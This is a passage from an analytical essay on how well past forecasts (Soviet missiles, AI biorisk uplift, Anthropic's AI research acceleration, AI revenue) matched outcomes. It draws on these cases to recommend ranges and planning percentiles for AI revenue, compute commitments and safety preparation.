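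The agencies also overestimated some weapons while underestimating others. In February 1960, when they expected at least 35 times too many Soviet ICBMs, they expected the Soviet Union to stop at 250 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not America. The Soviet Union built 709 of these launchers. The agencies had also expected about 700 Soviet medium bombers by 1958, and by 1960 there were more than twice as many. Garthoff attributes these errors to American analysts' assumption that Soviet planners shared their interest in weapons that could cross an ocean. Soviet leaders cared more about the American and allied forces near their borders.

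The analysts put too many of the missiles where Americans felt most threatened and too few everywhere else. A general tendency to overestimate or underestimate technology can't explain these errors, because the analysts were looking at similar missiles from the same country in the same year.

### Reactions and thresholds

Military estimators often had reason to forecast high. Garthoff reports that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. An analyst at a phone company had reason to forecast low, because a high number risked making the analyst look foolish.

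But too much insurance can be dangerous if a rival responds to it. Garthoff's broadest criticism is that American estimators treated Soviet plans as fixed, when those plans depended partly on what the United States did. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers to its arsenal from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. If fear of a missile gap encouraged the American build-up, the overestimates of the late 1950s helped cause the Soviet build-up that later forecasts missed. This is plausible but hard to prove, because Soviet leaders also wanted equality with the United States for political reasons.

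A forecast can also help to prevent what it predicts. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviet Union might eventually deploy up to 7,000 launchers for shooting down incoming missiles. The two countries then agreed in 1972 to restrict such defenses, and a 1974 protocol limited each to 100 launchers. Measured against that limit, the 7,000 was seventy times too high. But it described a possibility, and it was useful if it made American leaders keener on a treaty. British officials likewise planned evacuation and shelters partly because of the bombing forecasts. These measures must have saved some lives, but they are unlikely to account for a twentyfold error in deaths per ton.

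Rivals may also try to mislead forecasters, a problem phone companies didn't have with their customers, even if they struggled to predict how many they would get. The National Intelligence Estimate of September 1961 noted that the Soviets had worked hard to create an image of great ICBM strength through propaganda.

Strategic effects also tend to come at thresholds, so an error's importance depends on whether it crosses one. In August 1960, the agencies judged that the programs with 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963 would pose much the same threat for the rest of 1960. They expected either program to have enough missiles soon to devastate the main American cities, and enough by early 1961 to threaten the bomber bases, so the nearly twofold disagreement about eventual size made little difference at that stage. The gap between either program and the four launchers actually in service mattered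 much more, because it determined whether the Soviet Union could hope to destroy American bombers on the ground.

It can be impossible to tell how good a strategic forecast was, even after the fact. A CIA article on the accuracy of intelligence estimates points out that analysts can't check a great many of their judgments because the facts never become available. Missiles are the best-documented case partly because satellites can photograph them. Intentions can't be observed that way, and historians still argue about what Soviet leaders wanted in the 1970s.

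### AI and biological risk

Forecasters have already made large errors in both directions about whether AI will make it easier to cause an epidemic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated this risk and predicted when AI would reach various levels of skill in biology. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of specialists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

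Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and a partner organization found that a model had already reached it by April 2025. Those forecasts were more than five years too late. The median expert had estimated that AI reaching that level would raise the risk fivefold.

A later study found the opposite error. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory tasks. Some of the novices, chosen at random, could use AI as well as the internet. The median forecaster expected 27% of this group to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. The forecast was about five times the actual rate, a log error of −0.7. Of the novices without AI, 6.6% succeeded, so AI made no detectable difference.

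Superforecasters predicted that 16% of the volunteers with AI would succeed, and virology specialists predicted 40%, but only 5.2% did. The specialists were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner. But only about four people in the AI group finished, so a slightly different set of volunteers could have changed the result considerably. The AI models also dated from mid-2025 and were much weaker than today's.

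The two studies suggest that forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much this would help people in practice. Raising the forecast of practical help to correct for the underestimate of test performance would therefore have made it less accurate. Similarly, Wise found that predictions from 1890 to 1940 were more accurate about technologies than about their effects.

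The forecasts of the risk itself may never be checkable. In the study by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers for 2028 ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be little evidence against any of these forecasts, since even a forecaster who said 1% gave a 99% chance of no epidemic. The forecasters responded only modestly to evidence. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results, and they said they would roughly double their estimates if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

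### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI accelerates its own development, a small lead for one company or country could become a large one, so governments have good reason to want an accurate figure for the acceleration. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the real figure could plausibly be higher. From one of the company's leading indicators, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97.

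METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording understated the acceleration, though 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a trivial error by the standards of technology forecasting. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's help is a plausible cause.

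METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic report for drawing conclusions from a small staff survey that provided little evidence about risk.

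METR also made its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI. They would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

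The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, but summaries can easily omit that limit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, said Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Mistaking how much faster staff work for how much faster the company progresses would cause a much larger error. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, six times METR's figure for the company's progress. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and many experiments lead nowhere.

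The difference between 1.3 and 3 compounds over time. Suppose that at the old pace, the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every seven months. After two years at 1.3 times that pace, task length would be 22 times greater. At three times the pace, it would be about 1,250 times greater. Estimates of the present speed that differ by little more than a factor of two therefore lead to forecasts that differ by a factor of more than fifty, even if the speed stays constant. If better models keep making research faster, the gap grows more quickly.

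Outsiders can do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the details could help other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, and METR was at least able to tell readers where redactions affected its conclusions. But rival companies and governments have to judge Anthropic's speed largely from the models it releases, while its staff may already be using better models to build the next generation.

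## What the record implies for forecasting the stakes of AI

Forecasts for technologies that are already succeeding tend to be too low. AI is already succeeding, so current forecasts of AI companies' revenue over the next few years are probably too low as well. The same argument is much weaker for forecasts of AI's effect on the economy or the balance of power, which are what people usually mean by its stakes.

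### From the record to AI

Forecasters kept underestimating mobile phones and solar power after both had taken off. But part of that pattern comes from the choice of cases, since forecasters overestimated nuclear power and internet traffic after those had taken off too. Phones and solar panels kept getting cheaper, while reactors got more expensive. For forecasters to underestimate AI in the same way, the price of a given amount of useful work from AI probably has to keep falling, and customers have to respond by buying much more.

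AI is succeeding commercially. By October, Anthropic's base case for the end of 2026 was already too low by a factor of four because, like the phone and solar forecasts, it assumed a sharp slowdown. It is reasonable to expect more forecasts to be too low as long as forecasters keep assuming one.

Adoption alone doesn't show how large AI's economic effect will be, though. Forecasts of what AI will add to output over ten years range from Acemoglu's 0.7% to more than 900%, so they cannot all be too low. If Acemoglu's estimate were ten times too low, AI would add 7%, as Goldman Sachs forecast, and the forecasts of explosive growth would be more than a hundred times too high.

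Many forecasters also know this history and may have overcorrected for it. American intelligence agencies once predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles, found four, and then forecast too few for years. Short-term forecasts of AI revenue show little sign of overcorrection, since even the unusually optimistic respondents to the AI Digest survey guessed too low. Overcorrection is more likely in forecasts for 2040, which nobody can check against results for a long time.

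A shortage of power, chips or customers could also hold back growth. If data centers use 9% of American electricity in 2030, as the research institute EPRI thinks possible, their share could not then grow tenfold without taking nearly all of it. Revenue could still grow tenfold if companies earned more from each unit of electricity. A shortage of power or chips may only delay growth, as a shortage of network capacity did for mobile phones in Hong Kong. A shortage of customers would lower the level at which growth stops, but in the early years it can look the same as a shortage of supply.

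### Why a fixed correction fails

Multiplying all low forecasts by the same number is the simplest correction, but it can make the nearly accurate ones far too high. Someone who noticed that Anthropic's base case was too low by a factor of four might have quadrupled the company's other forecasts. Its forecast of revenue for the second quarter of 2026 was only 6% too low, so quadrupling it would have given 3.8 times the actual revenue.

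Any correction would have to depend at least on how many years ahead the forecast is for. If errors grew at the rate seen in the IEA's early 2016 solar projection, the multiplier would be 1.3 after one year and 16 after ten. Errors in mobile-phone forecasts grew about half as fast, which would make the multiplier about four after ten years. Nobody knows whether either rate applies to AI.

Epidemics show that a correction drawn from one case can fail badly in the next. Experts expected the 2014 Ebola outbreak to be worse than it was, and most of them later expected far fewer COVID-19 infections and deaths than there were. Lowering the COVID-19 forecasts to allow for the Ebola mistake would have made them worse. Both sets of forecasts had ranges that were too narrow, according to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19*. Fewer than half of the outcomes fell within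 the ranges that the experts thought had a 75% chance of containing them.

Engineers use fixed multipliers. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* mentions a suggestion that they multiply their estimate of the concrete a dam needs by three or even eight, but reports finding no published tests of such rules as a remedy for overconfidence. A safety factor makes sense for a dam because too little concrete is much worse than too much. This justifies building a stronger dam without changing the estimate of the load on it. Multiplying a forecast of AI's growth by eight for the same reason would confuse what is likely with what is worth preparing for.

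### Ranges from past errors

A better use of the record is to measure how large past errors were and give new forecasts a range to match. Farmer and Lafond did this for technology costs by backtesting 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years.

The forecast errors were not directly comparable, because the cost of DNA sequencing varied about 40 times as much from year to year as the cost of milk. Dividing each error by the technology's yearly variation put them on the same scale, and the errors for all the technologies then fitted a single predicted distribution fairly well. To get a range for a new forecast, a forecaster takes the range from that distribution and multiplies it by the yearly variation of the technology in question.

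*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* extends the method to Wright's law and gives a simple approximation:

variance of the log error = c × K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The logarithms are natural. K is the typical size of the yearly surprises, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the data. The factor c, about 1.4 in this study, accounts for how one year's surprise tends to carry over into the next.

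For solar panels, K was 0.145 and there were 40 yearly changes. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the median forecast is that costs will fall to 30% of their starting level in ten years, and the formula gives a 95% range from 9% to 97%. Even after four decades of steady progress, the ten-year range covers a factor of ten. With the same K but only five yearly changes, it would cover a factor of nearly 40.

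Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than projected, although there were fewer forecasts to check. Simply projecting the trend therefore didn't underestimate progress. This suggests that forecasts for solar power were too low because forecasters expected the trend to end.

The method has important limits for AI because it forecasts costs rather than revenue or impact, and AI companies have only a few years of meaningful sales. Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies because their costs showed no significant improvement, so the resulting ranges apply only to technologies known to be improving. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* warns that its data, taken from examples in earlier publications, probably have a strong sample bias. A range for AI built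 this way would be too narrow if AI could still turn out to be the kind of technology that researchers leave out.

Fitting a more elaborate model can make forecasts worse. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, examined several S-curve models of wind and solar power and found many of the results unreliable. Some models were overfitted, meaning that they matched random variation in past data so closely that they failed on new data. One model, fitted to data up to 2015, projected that wind and solar capacity would level off at about 1,800 GW in 2030, but global capacity had passed 2,400 GW by 2023.

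Baumgärtner and colleagues also tested another published method on mobile phones, where the outcome is known. The method estimates how fast a technology can spread from countries where growth seems to have peaked. With data up to 1995, it estimated that the typical country's fastest growth would be less than 2% of the population a year. The eventual figure was about 13%. Many countries had seemed past their peak only because growth had slowed temporarily.

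They recommend setting aside some of the data, building the model without it, and then testing how well the model predicts it. A researcher who does this repeatedly and keeps the best model is no longer running a fair test, so they also recommend reserving a final set of data to be used only once. Trancik, Baker and colleagues also call for simpler, testable models in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (2025). An S-curve fitted to four or five years of AI revenue could have almost any ceiling, and there is no spare data to check it against. Baumgärtner and colleagues accept that some questions can't be answered yet, and the ceiling for AI revenue is probably one of them.

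Expert judgment can fill part of the gap. A hybrid method proposed in 2021 uses several rounds to combine the judgments of technical specialists with those of people who understand adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, forecasters who read briefings on the policy, economic and social influences on a technology gave wider ranges than those who had no help. This is probably an improvement, because experts' ranges have often been too narrow, though wider ranges aren't always better.

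The hybrid method seems well suited to AI, because specialists' knowledge often covers only half of the question. In the trial of AI's help with laboratory work, the virology specialists were much further off than the skilled generalists. It may also help to ask experts about a design's complexity instead of its future cost, as *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes. An AI engineer may know how much work it takes to fit a model into a hospital's records system but have no idea what hospitals will spend on AI in 2030.

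### An illustration with AI revenue

This example, which is not a forecast, shows the effect of a realistic range. Suppose AI revenue starts at $105 billion a year, the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2026 based on Axios's figures. Suppose also that the median expectation is for revenue to double every year for four years, and that the average yearly growth rate, measured as a natural logarithm, has a standard deviation of 0.35.

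That standard deviation is an assumption, but a plausible one. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold in 2025, and it grew 4.8-fold, an error of about 0.35 on this scale. However, one year's error is weak evidence for a four-year range.

| Percentile | Average yearly growth | Revenue after four years | Relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 12% | $170 billion | 0.1 |
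| 10th | 28% | $280 billion | 0.17 |
| 25th | 58% | $650 billion | 0.39 |
| 50th | 100% | $1.7 trillion | 1 |
| 75th | 153% | $4.3 trillion | 2.6 |
| 95th | 256% | $16.8 trillion | 10 |

The 90% range extends tenfold in either direction. This assumes that the forecast misjudges growth by the same amount each year, so the errors compound over the four years and the standard deviation of the logarithm of the final value is 4 × 0.35, or 1.4. If each year's error were independent, the errors would partly cancel, and the range would extend only about threefold in either direction.

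Mean revenue is $4.5 trillion, 2.7 times the median. About half of that mean comes from the 8% of cases in which revenue exceeds $12 trillion, a tenth of a $120 trillion world economy. Those cases are the least believable, since customers have to pay for AI out of what they earn.

Capping revenue at $12 trillion lowers the mean to $3.2 trillion but leaves the median and the 75th percentile unchanged. The cap is uncertain, because AI might enlarge the economy, as some growth models predict. The mean of such a forecast, unlike the median, therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much of the world's income could go to AI companies.

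### Planning for a shortage or an excess

A planner who has a range of forecasts must still choose a single number, because a data center can only be built at one size. The right number depends on how much it costs to build too little compared with too much. Suppose each unit of capacity that a company lacks costs it $3 in lost business, and each idle unit costs $1. The company should keep adding capacity until the chance of needing the next unit falls to 25%, where the expected gain (25% of $3) equals the expected waste (75% of $1). It should therefore plan for the 75th percentile of demand, which in the example is 2.6 times the median.

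If an idle unit costs three times as much as a missing one, the same reasoning leads to building for the 25th percentile of the forecast, or 0.39 times the median. Two companies with the same forecast could therefore sensibly build data centers that differ in size by a factor of 6.6. A company that builds little may have the same expectations as its rivals but less money to lose.

For Anthropic, forecasting too high seems more dangerous than forecasting too low. Companies have to commit money to data centers a year or two before they know how much they will sell, a problem that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "cone of uncertainty", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a company that bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned $800 billion would go bankrupt. Its forecast would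 have been only 25% too high, which is excellent by the standards of this record.

Amodei also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as expected, give or take a year or two. That is a good forecast, but it isn't accurate enough to guide computer purchases. If revenue is growing tenfold a year, a one-year delay leaves it at a tenth of the expected amount.

Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Under the simple rule, this would make sense if an idle unit cost nine times as much as a missing one. The rule doesn't quite fit because it assumes every idle unit costs the same, while the unit that bankrupts a company costs far more than the one before it. A company that plans this way should expect to run short about nine times in ten,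 so Anthropic's capacity shortage in early 2026 isn't good evidence that its forecasts were careless.

Its commitments of $900.9 billion look much less cautious, but they stretch to 2045. About $70.7 billion is due in the year from October 2026. Spreading the rest of what it expects to incur by the end of 2030 evenly gives about $117 billion a year. The table compares that with Anthropic's revenue in the example, assuming it keeps its August 2026 share of the two companies' revenue, which was 62%.

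| Outcome in the example | Anthropic's revenue after four years | Revenue per dollar of commitments |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | $104 billion | $0.89 |
| 10th percentile | $173 billion | $1.48 |
| 25th percentile | $404 billion | $3.45 |
| Median | $1.04 trillion | $8.90 |

Anthropic could maintain its second-quarter ratio of $2.08 of revenue per dollar of computing if its revenue growth fell somewhere between the 10th and 25th percentiles, so its commitments are roughly consistent with what Amodei says about planning cautiously. At the 5th percentile, its revenue would still grow by 12% a year but would not cover the payments. If a median of doubling every year is too optimistic, the commitments are riskier than they appear here.

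The harm from an overestimate also depends on the contracts. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it, so late construction would postpone some of the bills. *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (Radar Digital, 2026) says that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total was subject to conditions or termination rights. Anthropic may therefore be able to avoid about a quarter of its commitments. The right to cancel a contract is worth paying extra for when demand could be ten times higher or lower than expected.

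### Safety preparation

The same rule applies to preparing for AI's risks, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and training officials to handle accidents. Preparing too little often does far more harm than preparing too much. If it does three times as much harm, the right level of AI progress to prepare for is again the 75th percentile. If it does 19 times as much, the right level is the 95th. The figures in the example don't carry over, because revenue is the wrong measure for this purpose.

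METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but the true figure could plausibly be 1.3 or 3 times. A safety team that prepares for a doubling has roughly an even chance of being too slow. If being late is much worse than being early, the team should prepare for something closer to three. It doesn't have to think three is the most likely figure, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

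But some preparations are dangerous in excess. Britain wasted little by printing a million unneeded burial forms in 1939, but American overestimates of Soviet missiles may have led both countries to build more of them. A government that exaggerates a rival's progress in AI might likewise rush to build powerful systems and skip safety tests. Strict limits on AI could also delay useful medicines. The case for a high percentile is therefore strongest for measures that are cheap, easy to reverse and unlikely to provoke anyone, such as systems for reporting accidents. For other measures, excess could do enough harm that the right percentile is the median or lower.

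### Signs that should change a forecast

The price of AI for a fixed task is among the most useful things to watch when updating a forecast. If prices fall and total spending rises, demand is responding strongly to price, and forecasts that assume today's price are too low. If prices stop falling, or spending falls with them, revenue forecasts should come down. Total revenue alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart, because it can rise for a while in either.

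Who is buying also matters. EconoTimes reports that by the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought it at least $10 million. Rapid growth in the number of customers outside software would suggest a new wave of adoption and justify a higher ceiling. If revenue growth came mostly from the 250 largest customers spending more, the ceiling might be closer than total revenue suggested.

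Delays in connecting data centers to the grid should push back a forecast's dates, but not necessarily reduce the size of the effect it predicts. Canceled contracts and finished capacity left idle are better evidence of weak demand, and would justify lowering the forecast's upper limit. If output per hour in the industries that buy AI rises faster than in similar industries that use little of it, and still does after the data are revised, the lowest forecasts of AI's economic impact will become hard to defend. More spending on data centers would not make those forecasts harder to defend, since it shows only what investors expect.

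A forecast should give a wider range when the current facts are in dispute. When the Financial Times cut its figure for OpenAI's run rate by more than a quarter, every projection that started from the old figure became doubtful, whatever growth rate it assumed. Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development should raise the top of the range more than the middle, because nobody knows how long the acceleration will last or whether customers will pay for the results.

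The forecaster's own record is another guide. If four of the last ten outcomes fell outside ranges meant to contain 90% of them, the next range should be wider. It should also move up if all four were above their ranges, but if two were above and two below, it only needs to be wider.
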